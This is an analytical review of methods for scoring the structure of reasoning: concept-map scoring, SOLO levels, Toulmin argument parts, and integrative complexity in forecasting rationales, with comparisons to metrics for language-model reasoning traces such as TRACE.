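Showing GPT-5.2 the physicians' explanation for a step raised its kappa from 0.677 to 0.795. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may have the medical knowledge but struggle to use it to update their beliefs. However, one of their sample explanations states that a finding makes pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis, which nearly reveals the rating. Testing their interpretation would require explanations that give the relevant medical facts without the conclusion.

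## Concept maps and levels of understanding in education

Each question in a script concordance test concerns one link between a new finding and a diagnosis. On a concept map, a student draws all the links that seem important and labels each one with its meaning. Teachers use these maps to see how a student's knowledge fits together. For written and spoken answers, some teachers use the SOLO taxonomy, a five-level scale based on how well an answer connects its points.

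### Scoring a small map

Shavelson, Lang and Lewin (1994), in *On Concept Maps as Potential "Authentic" Assessments in Science*, define a concept map as a set of nodes that stand for concepts and are joined by labelled lines. Two nodes and the line between them make a claim, or proposition, such as "cow – eats – grass". A concept map resembles the graphs that researchers extract from model traces, except that the student draws it and chooses the labels.

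Structural scoring gives points for the parts of a map. West and colleagues tested one set of weights in 2000 on 21 paediatric residents, in a study that D'Antoni, Zipp and Olson (2009), in *Interrater reliability of the mind map assessment rubric*, describe:

score = 2 × links + 5 × levels of hierarchy + 10 × cross-links + 1 × examples

A level is a row of concepts that are more specific than those above it. A cross-link joins two separate branches of the map.

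Suppose two students each draw a map of the animal kingdom. Student A writes that animals include mammals and fish, that mammals include bats and that fish include whales. Student A then adds two cross-links to show that fish feed their young on milk, as mammals do, and that whales breathe through gills, unlike bats. Student B also divides animals into mammals and fish, but puts whales under mammals and sharks under fish, and adds one cross-link to show that whales live in water, as sharks do. Both students give the humpback as an example of a whale.

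| Element | Student A, everything counted | Student A, true parts only | Student B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Levels below the top | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Cross-links | 2 × 10 = 20 | 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 17 | 29 |

Student A leads by ten points when all parts of the map are scored but trails by twelve when only the true parts are. The lead comes entirely from one extra cross-link, which earns as many points as five ordinary links.

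West's rules credit only valid links, so a careful rater would give scores of 17 and 29, while a program that can't judge truth would give 39 and 29. But even a true link can be worthless, such as "sharks are not mammals", which Student B could add to join two branches. Novak and Gowin, whose 1984 rules Shavelson and colleagues reproduce, warned that a student can draw a cross-link between almost any two concepts. They gave ten points only to cross-links that were both valid and significant, and two points to valid ones that brought no ideas together. Three trivial cross-links would earn six points under their rule, or 30 from a rater who gave each one full credit.

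### Residents before and after a course

West and colleagues tested whether map scores rise when people learn. The 21 residents drew a concept map about seizures, attended three teaching sessions and drew another. Three blinded raters scored the maps. Total scores rose significantly (p = 0.03), and so did the points for links and cross-links. All the residents took the course, so the study can't show how much they would have gained just from drawing a second map.

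The raters' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 on the first maps and 0.74 to 0.88 on the later ones. In a second study, West's team compared structural scoring with relational scoring, which rates the quality of each link but not the map's overall shape. Raters agreed more on the relational scores (0.96 and 0.91, against 0.65 and 0.84), but those scores were less sensitive to changes and differences between maps. This may be because teaching helps people connect topics. Structural scoring gives ten points for such a connection, while relational scoring treats it as one more link.

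D'Antoni and colleagues adapted West's weights for mind maps, which also use drawings and colour, by adding five points for every picture and every colour. Three examiners scored mind maps that 66 new medical students had made from a short text about cacti. The intraclass correlation was 0.86 for the total, which D'Antoni and colleagues take as strong reliability, but only 0.05 for links and 0.23 for hierarchy. One examiner gave an average of 39 points for links and the other two gave 1 and 4, so they evidently had different ideas of what a link was. Much of their agreement on the total seems to come from the pictures (0.86) and colours (0.73), and drawing more pictures would have been the most dependable way for a student to raise the score. Despite the high correlation for the total, one examiner's totals averaged 175 and another's averaged 279.

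### 128 kinds of map

Teachers mean different things by a concept map. Some give students the concepts, while others ask students to supply them. Some require a hierarchy or provide a blank diagram to fill in. Shavelson and colleagues found seven such choices in the literature. With two options for each, there are 2⁷, or 128, ways to run the exercise, not counting differences in scoring. Researchers nevertheless interpreted all of them as measuring the structure of a student's knowledge.

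There was little evidence that the scores were reliable or valid. Only one of the reviewed studies, by Lomask and colleagues in Connecticut, properly examined the reliability of scoring. Four teachers turned students' essays into maps and compared these with an expert's map. Reliability ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, depending on the topic and what the teachers counted. That is good for such an indirect procedure, but the researchers had dropped some scores from a teacher who often disagreed with the other three.

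A few studies compared map scores with other measures. Anderson and Huang found that map scores correlated 0.69 with an essay on the same unit, 0.66 with a standardised science test and 0.49 with science grades. The highest correlation, 0.74, was with a test of general school ability. Map scores may therefore partly reflect general ability, so a correlation with science tests doesn't show that the map captures how students organise their knowledge of science.

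Shavelson and colleagues also worried that if a state used maps in important exams, a teacher could hand out an expert's map and have students memorise it. The students would then reproduce well-connected knowledge without having made any of the connections themselves.

### Does a good map have to be a hierarchy?

The five points for each level are based on a theory that people store knowledge with general ideas at the top and specific ones below. Some subjects are not organized this way. In chemistry, for example, the parts of an atom fit under the heading "atom" more neatly than ions, molecules and compounds fit under any one heading.

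In *On The Validity Of Concept Map-Base Assessment Interpretations*, Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and Schultz (1997) tested whether students should have to draw concept maps as hierarchies. The 48 participants came from two high school chemistry classes, one of which mapped atoms and the other ions and compounds. Half of each class were told to put general terms above specific ones, and the other half could arrange the 17 given concepts however they liked.

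Raters gave each proposition 0 to 4 points. "Compounds that give off H⁺ when dissolved in water are acids" earned full marks, whereas "acids are a different concept from compounds" counted as valid but showed no understanding. The raters also computed two proportions, using a reference map drawn up from the maps of experts, teachers and researchers:

convergence = valid propositions / propositions expected from the reference map

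salience = valid propositions / all propositions the student drew

The reference map for atoms had 25 expected propositions. A student who drew only five, all valid, would have a salience of 100% but a convergence of 20%. Salience therefore favours students who write only what they are sure of.

| Topic and instructions | Accuracy points | Convergence | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms, hierarchy required | 36.9 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
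| Atoms, free arrangement | 40.3 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Ions and compounds, hierarchy required | 28.3 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Ions and compounds, free arrangement | 29.0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Requiring a hierarchy made no significant difference to any score on either topic. With 12 students in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points.

Ruiz-Primo and colleagues also tried to measure how hierarchical the maps were, using the four best maps from each group. In a strict hierarchy, everything descends from one concept and no concept has two others directly above it. None of the maps met this standard, but nearly all were hierarchies by a second criterion, since around 80% to 90% of their links ran between a more general and a more specific concept. The researchers therefore called their result inconclusive.

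Their definition also reveals a conflict in the traditional scoring, which awards points for both levels of hierarchy and cross-links. A cross-link often gives a concept a second parent in another branch, which makes the map less strictly hierarchical. Since knowledgeable people tend to draw many cross-links, the points for levels are harder to defend than the points for cross-links.

### Correct claims and test scores

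If structure adds little, a teacher could just count the correct propositions in a map. Rice, Ryan and Samson (1998), in *Using concept maps to assess student learning in the science classroom*, did this for a year in seventh-grade life science classes, basing the scoring on what the lessons were supposed to teach. The scores correlated highly with each unit's multiple-choice test and with state and national tests. This is good evidence that maps can measure factual knowledge, but it does little to support a structural metric, because counting correct propositions is close to checking many small answers.

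Even then, the correlations can be low. In the chemistry experiment, raters agreed almost perfectly on the proposition scores (reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99), but the scores correlated only weakly with a multiple-choice test (0.18 to 0.39). Ruiz-Primo and colleagues concluded that the two tests measured overlapping but different kinds of knowledge. The multiple-choice test was also short and not very reliable (0.56 for atoms and 0.71 for ions and compounds), which would have lowered the correlations.

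Traditional structural scoring did worse in a study of 65 first-year medical students in India. Agarwal, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Applicability of Concept Maps to Assess Higher Order Thinking*, scored physiology maps with West's criteria and found a correlation of 0.07 with a 20-question test. With 65 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.31. The paper gives a cross-link 0.1 points and an ordinary link 0.2. West's criteria make a cross-link worth five times as much as an ordinary link, so unless those figures are a misprint, the study did not quite test West's weights.

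Agarwal and colleagues still favour the maps, partly because students scored higher on them (15.5 out of 20, compared with 14.3). That comparison means little, because a map has no maximum score and the researchers had to convert the points to a scale of 20. They also argue that the maps better separated strong students from weak ones. However, they identified the strong students by adding the two scores, which favours the test with the wider spread, here the maps.

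A correlation with a test on the same topic can also arise because some students do well in every subject. Klein, Chung and colleagues (2002), in *The validity of knowledge mapping*, therefore tested children on two topics, hearing and vision, using maps, essays and multiple-choice questions. If maps measure knowledge of a topic, a child's map of hearing should agree better with their essay on hearing than with their map of vision. The results of this comparison were mixed, although the maps distinguished more competent children from less competent ones.

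### Virtual patients and the number of links

Medical students can draw a concept map while they work through a virtual patient, a computer simulation of a case. Each map has nodes for findings, possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. Because the student also submits a final diagnosis, researchers can compare the map with that diagnosis instead of with another test of knowledge.

In *Uncovering the relation between clinical reasoning and diagnostic accuracy*, Hege, Kononowicz and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,393 maps that 317 students made for 97 virtual patients. The student's first diagnosis was right in 59% of the maps, and a later one was right in 13%. In the other 28%, the student gave up and asked for the answer.

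The number of nodes and links did not differ significantly between students whose diagnosis was correct on the first attempt and those who needed more attempts. Students who gave up had drawn fewer of both, spent less time on the case and were less confident. A small map may therefore be a sign that a student has lost interest or is stuck, but a large map does not show that the diagnosis is right. Case difficulty could also explain some of the difference, since the three groups were not working on the same cases.

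Link counts had little chance of predicting anything in this study because the students mostly listed things instead of connecting them. The average map contained only 0.76 links.

### Do better connections go with the right diagnosis?

Kononowicz, Torre and colleagues (2023), in *The association between quality of connections and diagnostic accuracy*, used the same mapping tool to test whether the quality of links matters more than their number. The maps came from a course for fifth-year medical students in Kraków. Again, only a minority of maps (623 of 3,382, or 18%) had any links, even though students were instructed to draw them.

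The researchers chose four patients, with enterocolitis, pneumonia, ulcerative colitis and a narrowed aortic valve. From 176 maps of these cases, they selected 40 made by 32 students. Twenty were by students whose first diagnosis was right, and the other twenty by students whose first diagnosis was wrong.

Two of the researchers scored every link using the study's *Rubric for assessing the quality of the connections* (2023). They gave 2 points to a valid, direct and helpful link, such as cough to pneumonia. They gave 1 point to a link that was correct but unimportant, unclear or indirect (for example, a blood gas test is several steps removed from heart failure), and 0 to one that was incorrect or meaningless. The raters agreed well before they discussed their differences, with a kappa of 0.85.

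| | First diagnosis right | First diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 20 | 20 |
| Number of concepts | No significant difference | |
| Number of links | No significant difference | |
| Total score for link quality | 12.13 | 9.09 |

The difference of about three points was statistically significant (p = 0.03) after the researchers adjusted for the number of links. They give no standardised effect size, but a p-value of 0.03 with 20 maps per group implies a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. By the same rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 points, which is too small to matter, to 5.8 points, which is large enough for a teacher to notice in a single map.

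Kononowicz and colleagues conclude that the quality of connections, not their quantity, indicates diagnostic accuracy. The part about quantity doesn't follow from these 40 maps. The researchers used three ranges of link counts (1–10, 11–15 and 16–30) to make the two groups comparable, which largely removed any difference in quantity before they compared the groups. This was a sensible way to isolate quality, but the earlier study, with its nearly linkless maps, remains the main evidence that link counts don't predict a correct first diagnosis.

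The finding about quality may also arise because the score for link quality partly measures the same mistake as the diagnosis. Under the rubric, a link can lose points because one of its concepts is wrong or does not belong among the possible diagnoses. A student who pursues the wrong disease will probably draw several links to it, and the raters may mark these down because they know what the patient has. Kononowicz and colleagues do not report that the raters were unaware of which students had been right. A judge model that has seen the answer may similarly lower its marks for the reasoning.

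The groups might also have differed in their mix of patients, because the paper describes matching maps on the number of links but not on the case. If more of the maps with wrong diagnoses were about a harder case, its difficulty could explain both the errors and the poorer links. A stronger test would have students draw links for the same patient and have raters score them without knowing the students' diagnoses.

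Even so, the result fits what Banfi and colleagues found in model traces, where the types of arrows carried more information than the graph's size and density. The raw total is a poor measure of link quality for a teacher to use, because it rises with every link that isn't plainly wrong. Ten unimportant links earn 10 points, more than the 8 earned by four excellent ones. Kononowicz and colleagues avoided this problem with a statistical adjustment, which a teacher with one map can't make. An average score per link would stop rewarding padding but would favour students who draw only one or two safe links.

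### The SOLO levels

The Australian academics John Biggs and Kevin Collis developed SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the University of Auckland's *Cognitive Processes in asTTle*, New Zealand's asTTle school tests use it to classify the thinking that their questions require. SOLO gives one level to the whole answer, whereas a scheme such as Toulmin's labels the separate parts of an argument.

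A teaching guide from UNSW, a university in Sydney, illustrates the levels with a question about what causes traffic problems. The answers below are invented.

| Level | What the answer does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Misses the point | "Traffic problems are when the traffic is bad." |
| Unistructural | Makes one relevant point | "There are too many cars." |
| Multistructural | Lists several separate points | "There are too many cars, the roads are narrow and the buses are slow." |
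| Relational | Explains how the points affect one another | "Cars hold up the buses, so more people drive, which slows the buses even more." |
| Extended abstract | Applies the idea beyond the question | "Each driver saves time but delays everyone else. Overfishing works the same way, so a charge might help with both." |

The UNSW guide describes the first three levels as mainly quantitative and the last two as mainly qualitative. Up to the third level, SOLO works much like a count of ideas, so a student can move up by listing more. To place a student at the fourth level instead of the third, a rater must decide whether the student has connected the ideas or only put "because" between them.

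### Agreement about the level

Raters often disagree about SOLO levels. *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (Coleman, 2017) reviews studies of several such scales. Most of the studies report moderate to good agreement, but the results for SOLO are among the weaker ones.

| Study | Material | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tsui and colleagues | Term papers by 17 students, nine levels | Correlation 0.60 |
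| Tsui and colleagues | Case answers by 11 students, five levels | Correlation 0.66 |
| Leung | Design answers by 79 students | Correlation 0.49 |

Researchers usually want a correlation of at least 0.70. Tsui, Chan and colleagues (2002) had trained their raters, and the same raters reached 0.93 when they scored the term papers with Bloom's taxonomy, a better-known scale of thinking skills. Leung (2000), in *Assessment for Learning*, marked the design answers alongside a teacher after they had met to discuss the marking. When Leung marked the same work again, his first and second marks correlated at 0.71, so even a single rater was not very consistent.

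Tsui and colleagues concluded that dividing the middle levels more finely had improved agreement. Coleman argues that their figures show the opposite, since the nine-level version had the lower correlation. The figures can't really support either view, because they come from different students and tasks, and a difference of 0.06 between the correlations is tiny with samples of 17 and 11.

A correlation can also hide disagreement, because a rater who always chose one level higher than a colleague would still correlate perfectly with that colleague. *How to enhance and assess reflection in specialist training* reports agreement, a stricter measure, for eight recorded discussions between doctors in training and their supervisors. The raters agreed on 83% of the ratings, with a kappa of 0.70. But the sample was small and six of the recordings ended up at the top level overall, so the study provides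 little evidence about how well raters can separate the middle levels.

### Can a false answer be relational?

Suppose a student explains traffic problems this way: "Trees beside the road use up the oxygen that engines need. Weak engines slow the cars down, and the longer queue leaves even less oxygen for the cars behind." The answer connects its points into a single explanation, so its structure is relational, even though every step is false. Another student's answer, "There are too many cars", is true but only unistructural.

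SOLO's users disagree on how to classify such an answer. *ToST* (2026), which describes an AI tutor that asks students guiding questions, uses SOLO on the grounds that it measures how students organise knowledge rather than "surface correctness". But the paper's description of SOLO's lowest level includes answers with incorrect information, so the explanation about trees could belong at the fourth level or the first.

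If a rater ignores whether an answer is true, confident nonsense can earn a high SOLO level. If the rater requires the connections to be true, the level depends on knowledge of the subject, and one factual mistake can lower it. Most teachers probably do something in between, which may be one reason they disagree about levels.

This also makes correlations with achievement hard to interpret. Students who know more can list more points, connect them more easily and make fewer mistakes, so their SOLO levels and exam marks would rise together even if structure itself didn't matter. To show that the level adds information beyond how much students know, a study would have to compare students who made the same number of correct points and test whether those who connected them did better later.

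### Automated scoring

Programs have scored parts of concept maps for years. In the study by Hege and colleagues, the software compared each student's nodes with an expert's map and recognised synonyms, so it could give feedback without a teacher. But experts differ even when they reach the same diagnosis. *Collaborative Development of Feedback Concept Maps for Virtual Patient–Based Clinical Reasoning Education*, a 2025 study, therefore had experts build reference maps together. A map that several experts accept is less likely to reflect one doctor's habits. A student could still get no credit for a sensible link that the group left out, just as the script concordance test penalises minority opinions.

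Language models make it possible to score free text as well. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) proposes oral exams in which an AI system assigns SOLO levels during the conversation. The system's instructions contain only the general definitions of the levels, with no graded examples or subject-specific content. If it is unclear whether an answer reaches a level, the system asks the student to clarify.

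According to the proposal, SOLO removes the ambiguity that leads students to dispute their marks. The level of agreement between trained human raters gives little reason to expect this. General definitions also don't settle whether a false explanation can count as relational. The follow-up questions could help a student who understands the material but gave a short answer, though they might also prompt a connection the student had not thought of.

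Students who write poorly may face a further disadvantage. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) compared AI scores with experts' ratings of how well students understood a physics problem about a spacewalk. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini each scored every explanation ten times using the experts' scheme. As the title states, the AI scores underestimated the understanding of students with weaker language skills. The study used a scheme with three levels of conceptual understanding, not SOLO. The risk may be greater with SOLO, because students show that ideas are connected mainly through words such as "because", "so" and "unless".

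## Scoring the parts and complexity of an argument

A SOLO level describes a whole answer, so it doesn't show which part of an argument is missing. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts, and teachers and AI researchers have since built scores from them. Psychologists who study political judgement use a different measure, integrative complexity, to rate texts by how far the writer or speaker recognises and combines several points of view.

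### Toulmin's six parts

One of Toulmin's own examples is an argument about the nationality of a man called Harry.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Harry is a British subject. |
| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | Harry was born in Bermuda. |
| Warrant | Explains why the data support the claim | People born in Bermuda are British subjects. |
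| Backing | Gives grounds for trusting the warrant | The nationality laws say so. |
| Qualifier | Shows how firmly the claim holds | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Names circumstances in which the claim would fail | Unless Harry has become an American. |

A sentence's label depends on its role in the argument. "Harry was born in Bermuda" is data here, but it would be the claim in a dispute about Harry's birthplace. This makes labelling difficult even for experienced researchers. *TAPping into Argumentation* (Erduran, Simon and Osborne, 2004) discusses a lesson in which a pupil objects to a theory about the moon's phases by saying that the moon doesn't give out light. The paper calls this sentence a rebuttal at one point and data at another.

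### From parts to quality levels

Erduran and colleagues worked with 12 science teachers in and around London, whose pupils were aged 12 to 14. They first scored whole-class discussions by counting the parts in each argument. A claim with data counts as two parts, and adding a warrant makes three. Each teacher taught a lesson on whether a new zoo should get funding, then repeated it a year later with different pupils. Arguments with four or five parts were significantly more common in the second year.

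The study had no control classes, and its count of argument parts partly measures the teaching. Pupils filled in writing frames that asked for a position, reasons and support for those reasons. Teachers also supplied some of the parts. When one pupil said that caged animals might get angry and dangerous, the teacher added that captivity may alter their behaviour, and the researchers counted this as the warrant. Each teacher's lessons had a similar mix of parts in both years, even though the pupils were different.

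The researchers also had trouble telling data from warrants and warrants from backing, so for small-group discussions they grouped all three as support for a claim and based the score mainly on rebuttals. They counted any reply that challenges the other side's evidence or reasoning as a rebuttal, which is a broader definition than Toulmin's, where a rebuttal refers to exceptional circumstances.

| Level | What the discussion contains |
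|---|---|
| 1 | Opposing claims without support |
| 2 | Claims with support but no rebuttal |
| 3 | Claims with support and an occasional weak rebuttal |
| 4 | A claim with a clearly identifiable rebuttal |
| 5 | An extended argument with more than one rebuttal |

Rebuttals get so much weight because two people who only state and support their own views can argue indefinitely without examining each other's reasons. A creationist and a Darwinist, for example, could both do this fluently, and neither would have cause to reconsider.

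In six teachers' classes, the share of arguments at level 3 or above rose from 40% at the start of the school year to 55% at the end. Erduran and colleagues do not claim that the rise is statistically significant. They had also chosen these teachers for their success in the first year, and the pupils discussed different topics at the end of the year, so the rise is weak evidence that the teaching worked.

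### Well-formed arguments for false claims

Suppose one pupil says that the moon has phases because we see different amounts of its sunlit side. A classmate replies, "That can't be right, because the moon shines at night, when there is no sunlight for it to reflect." The classmate challenges the first pupil's reasoning and gives a reason, so the exchange could reach level 4 even though the classmate is wrong. Two pupils who state opposing views without giving reasons stay at level 1, even if one of them is right.

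Wu and Stapleton (2015), in *Assessing the quality of arguments in students' persuasive writing*, were concerned that an argument can look exemplary on the surface and still have very weak substance. They picked six essays with exemplary structure from those written by 125 high school students in Hong Kong, and asked 46 doctoral students to rate the reasoning. This design can show whether good structure guarantees good reasoning, but not whether the two usually go together, because the raters saw no essays with poor structure.

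Later schemes therefore scored the science as well. The review *Analytic Frameworks for Assessing Dialogic Argumentation in Online Learning Environments* (Clark, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) treats formal structure and conceptual quality as separate categories of assessment. In *Assessing dialogic argumentation in online environments*, Clark and Sampson (2008) noted that few schemes connected the two and proposed one that does. It records the level of opposition in a discussion, the grounds students give and the quality of their scientific ideas. Trained coders agreed well when they used it.

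McNeill and Krajcik adapt a general rubric for scientific explanations to each task. In one chemistry task, students have to use properties such as density and melting point to decide whether samples are the same substance. The rubric for that task requires the right scientific principle as well as a claim with evidence, so a well-structured argument based on false chemistry can't earn full marks. The drawbacks are that every task needs a new rubric and the score is no longer independent of the answer.

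### Toulmin's parts in model traces

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) applies Toulmin's scheme to reasoning traces without checking whether the science is correct. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a small language model to label each one. The labels are Toulmin's six parts and two from the psychologist John Flavell's theory of metacognition: monitoring, such as "Wait, I need to be more careful", and evaluation, which judges whether a piece of reasoning is right. A sentence can have several labels or none.

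The score combines the quality of individual sentences with the quality of the moves between them:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity compares each sentence's labels with a list of ten allowed combinations. A sentence labelled only as a claim, data, a warrant, backing or an evaluation gets 1, as do five pairs, such as a claim with data. Other sentences get partial credit for their closest match on the list:

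credit = labels in common / all different labels in the two sets

A claim with a qualifier shares one of two labels with a plain claim, so it gets 0.5. A sentence that contains only a qualifier, a rebuttal or monitoring gets 0. State validity is the average of these scores over all the sentences.

Transition coherence looks at each pair of neighbouring sentences that have labels:

transition coherence = ½ × [(good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1]

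Moving from a warrant to a claim or from monitoring to data is a good transition. Bad transitions include monitoring followed by more monitoring and a qualifier followed by another qualifier. A trace with equal numbers of good and bad transitions scores 0.5.

These rules penalise parts of an argument that Toulmin considered important. If Harry's argument is written as five sentences and the claim includes "presumably", the data, warrant and backing get 1 each, the qualified claim gets 0.5 and the rebuttal gets 0. State validity is then 3.5/5, or 0.70. Deleting "presumably" and the rebuttal raises it to 1.00 but makes the argument less careful. Erduran and colleagues treated rebuttals as the best sign of quality, so their score and state validity can move in opposite directions on the same text.

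Kim and Yang present a trace from GPT-oss-20B as an example of poor structure. The model had to diagnose a young man who had been withdrawn for six weeks and thought that aliens were sending him messages through the television. It ruled out brief reactive psychosis because there had been no stressful event, and schizophrenia because the symptoms had not lasted long enough, then correctly chose schizophreniform disorder. The two sentences that ruled out the alternatives earned no state credit, and the trace scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the correct answer to recall rather than systematic deduction, but eliminating alternatives is an ordinary part of diagnosis.

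In another example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a chemistry question incorrectly but scored 0.86. It assumed that oxygen reacts faster in acid because more protons are available, then drew its conclusion in well-labelled steps.

The labels are moderately reliable. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences and agreed with a kappa of 0.67. Against their labels, the program's F1 score averaged 0.67. It was highest for qualifiers (0.82) and lowest for warrants (0.55), which the science-education researchers had also found difficult.

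### What the TRACE correlation compares

Kim and Yang collected 26,320 question-and-answer samples, with up to 100 questions from each of 39 benchmarks and answers from seven models. They averaged the TRACE scores for each model on each benchmark and correlated the 273 averages with accuracy. The correlation was 0.74, compared with −0.15 for the number of tokens.

| What stays the same | Correlation with accuracy |
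|---|---|
| Nothing (273 model-benchmark pairs) | 0.74 |
| The model (39 benchmarks for each) | 0.78 to 0.91 |
| The benchmark group (seven models for each) | about −0.2 to 0.9 |
| The question | Not tested |

The third row is calculated from Kim and Yang's average results for seven groups of benchmarks. Across the seven models, the correlation is about 0.9 on GPQA, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.3 on the AIME competition problems. It is lowest on ARC, a set of school science questions that most of the models answered nearly perfectly. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but TRACE evidently ranks models poorly on some tests. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same score, 0.58, although DeepSeek-R1 solved 92% and Claude 32%.

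The correlation is strongest across benchmarks, but difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation there, since harder questions may cause more hesitation and TRACE subtracts points for it. Kim and Yang also found higher scores for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all six subject areas, but each area mixes easy and hard questions. We can't tell from their data whether the better-scoring of two attempts at the same question is more likely to be right.

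The researchers also used accuracy to design the score. They tried every permutation of candidate transitions and kept the sets that had the highest correlation with benchmark accuracy. Like the Failed-Step Fraction, a score chosen this way should be tested on new questions, but they do not report a separate test set for the final correlation.

One experiment did compare answers to the same question, though it measured a judge model's preference instead of accuracy. GPT-4.1 chose between responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The response it preferred had the higher TRACE score in 64.4% of mathematics comparisons, 55.8% of coding comparisons and 50.0% of creative-writing comparisons, where 50% is chance.

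The mathematics result is much less impressive when compared with the result for length. Predicting that the longer response would win was right only 36.8% of the time. Unless there were ties, predicting that the shorter one would win would have been right 63.2% of the time, almost as often as TRACE, without labelling any sentences.

### Integrative complexity

Toulmin's parts describe how a writer supports a claim, but a writer can support a claim well without considering other views. Integrative complexity, which dates from the 1960s, measures how many perspectives a text recognises and how it connects them, on a scale from 1 to 7. A text at level 1 treats an issue as simply right or wrong. Level 3 requires at least two developed perspectives, level 5 requires explicit connections between them, and level 7 requires an explicit account of complex interactions or trade-offs. The even levels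 are for texts that only imply what the next odd level requires.

Two explanations from a 2019 forecasting tournament illustrate the scale. The forecasters were estimating whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote that the country had recently tested shorter-range weapons, was not afraid to do so and would probably test again. A scoring program gave this explanation 1.5. The other described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, noted that the American president was distracted, and then pointed out that too much attention could cause trouble with China. This longer explanation scored 4.

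Researchers distinguish two forms of complexity. Dialectical complexity involves tension between competing views: "Stalled talks make a launch more likely. However, a launch could anger China." Elaborative complexity adds reasons for the same view: "Stalled talks make a launch more likely. Moreover, the army wants to test a new design." Earlier work linked dialectical complexity with lower confidence and elaborative complexity with higher confidence. Political forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, so only dialectical complexity should correlate with better forecasts.

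### Which forecasters were more accurate?

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for events such as elections, epidemics and missile launches, and explained each forecast in a written rationale. The forecasts could be checked against what happened, so accuracy did not depend on anyone's opinion of the writing.

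The first study used the 2019 tournament, whose participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They worked alone but could read one another's forecasts. The researchers selected each forecaster's first rationale for each question, dropped those with fewer than ten words, and kept people with at least ten rationales. They also removed forecasts made when the outcome was already almost certain. This left 27,507 rationales by 485 people, averaging 73 words each.

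They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. To allow for difficulty, they subtracted each forecaster's score from the score of a combined forecast made for the same question on the same day. If an event happened after a forecaster gave it 70% and the combined forecast gave it 60%, the difference is 0.16 − 0.09, or 0.07 in the forecaster's favour. They then averaged these differences for each person.

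One program scored the rationales for complexity, and another counted tentative words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems". Karvetski and colleagues built a third to detect comparison classes, groups of similar past events that help a forecaster estimate how often something happens. For example, one forecaster noted that North Korea's last medium-range or longer-range launch had been in 2017.

They trained this program on 100 pairs of rationales. Both rationales in a pair answered the same question, but only one used a comparison class, so that the program would not simply learn the topics. It relies on words such as "average", "last" and "year". On more than 300 new rationales, its scores correlated 0.52 with one researcher's blind ratings. That is good enough for averages over many rationales, but the program will often be wrong about a single one.

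The second study covered the Good Judgment Project, a team in an earlier IARPA tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015. It used 69,263 rationales and treated each person's results for one year as a separate case, for a total of 1,948 cases. It again measured accuracy relative to other people's forecasts on the same question. The table shows how each feature of a person's writing correlated with that person's accuracy.

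| Feature of the rationales | 2019 tournament | 2010–2015 tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Word count | 0.12 | below 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | below 0.28 |

In both studies, only the first three features in the table predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did. The advantage of dialectical over elaborative complexity supports the prediction. The correlations are modest, though. Dialectical complexity has a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy and so accounts for about 4% of the variation in it, which means a manager couldn't reliably pick the better of two forecasters by reading their explanations.

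Length is a particular problem for the complexity scores. In the first study, word count correlated above 0.70 with all three. In the second, each additional word went with a rise of 0.007 in integrative complexity. By that estimate, 16 more words go with the same rise as being a "superforecaster", a member of a group selected for accuracy in earlier years.

The correlations in the second study may also be larger than those in the first partly because the tournament pooled untrained people working alone with trained teams and superforecasters. In the fourth year, untrained individuals wrote an average of 28 words per rationale and superforecasters wrote 83. Superforecasters were also much more accurate, so some of the correlation comes from differences between the groups. The first study had no such groups.

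Tentative words, which are similar to the hedges in model traces, had no consistent relationship with forecasting accuracy. An earlier study by Zong, Ritter and Hovy found that better forecasters used more of them. The 2019 data show the same pattern, but the larger dataset shows almost no relationship. Training may have hidden a relationship, since it made forecasters more accurate and their writing less tentative.

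These comparisons are between people, so they don't show why the features correlate with accuracy. Adding "however" to a finished explanation would not change the forecast, but people who work harder on a question may look up past cases, consider objections and also make better forecasts.

### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to training and teams, which provides better evidence about causes. Training covered comparison classes, combining sources, and common biases. Teams had about 15 members, who justified their forecasts to one another. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how much each condition added to accuracy and to the length of a rationale. They measured the accuracy gains in standard deviations of forecasters' scores on a question.

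| Condition | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.09 | +16 |
| Teamwork | +0.18 | +9 |
| Superforecaster group | +0.23 | +26 |
| Process accountability | +0.04 | +21 |

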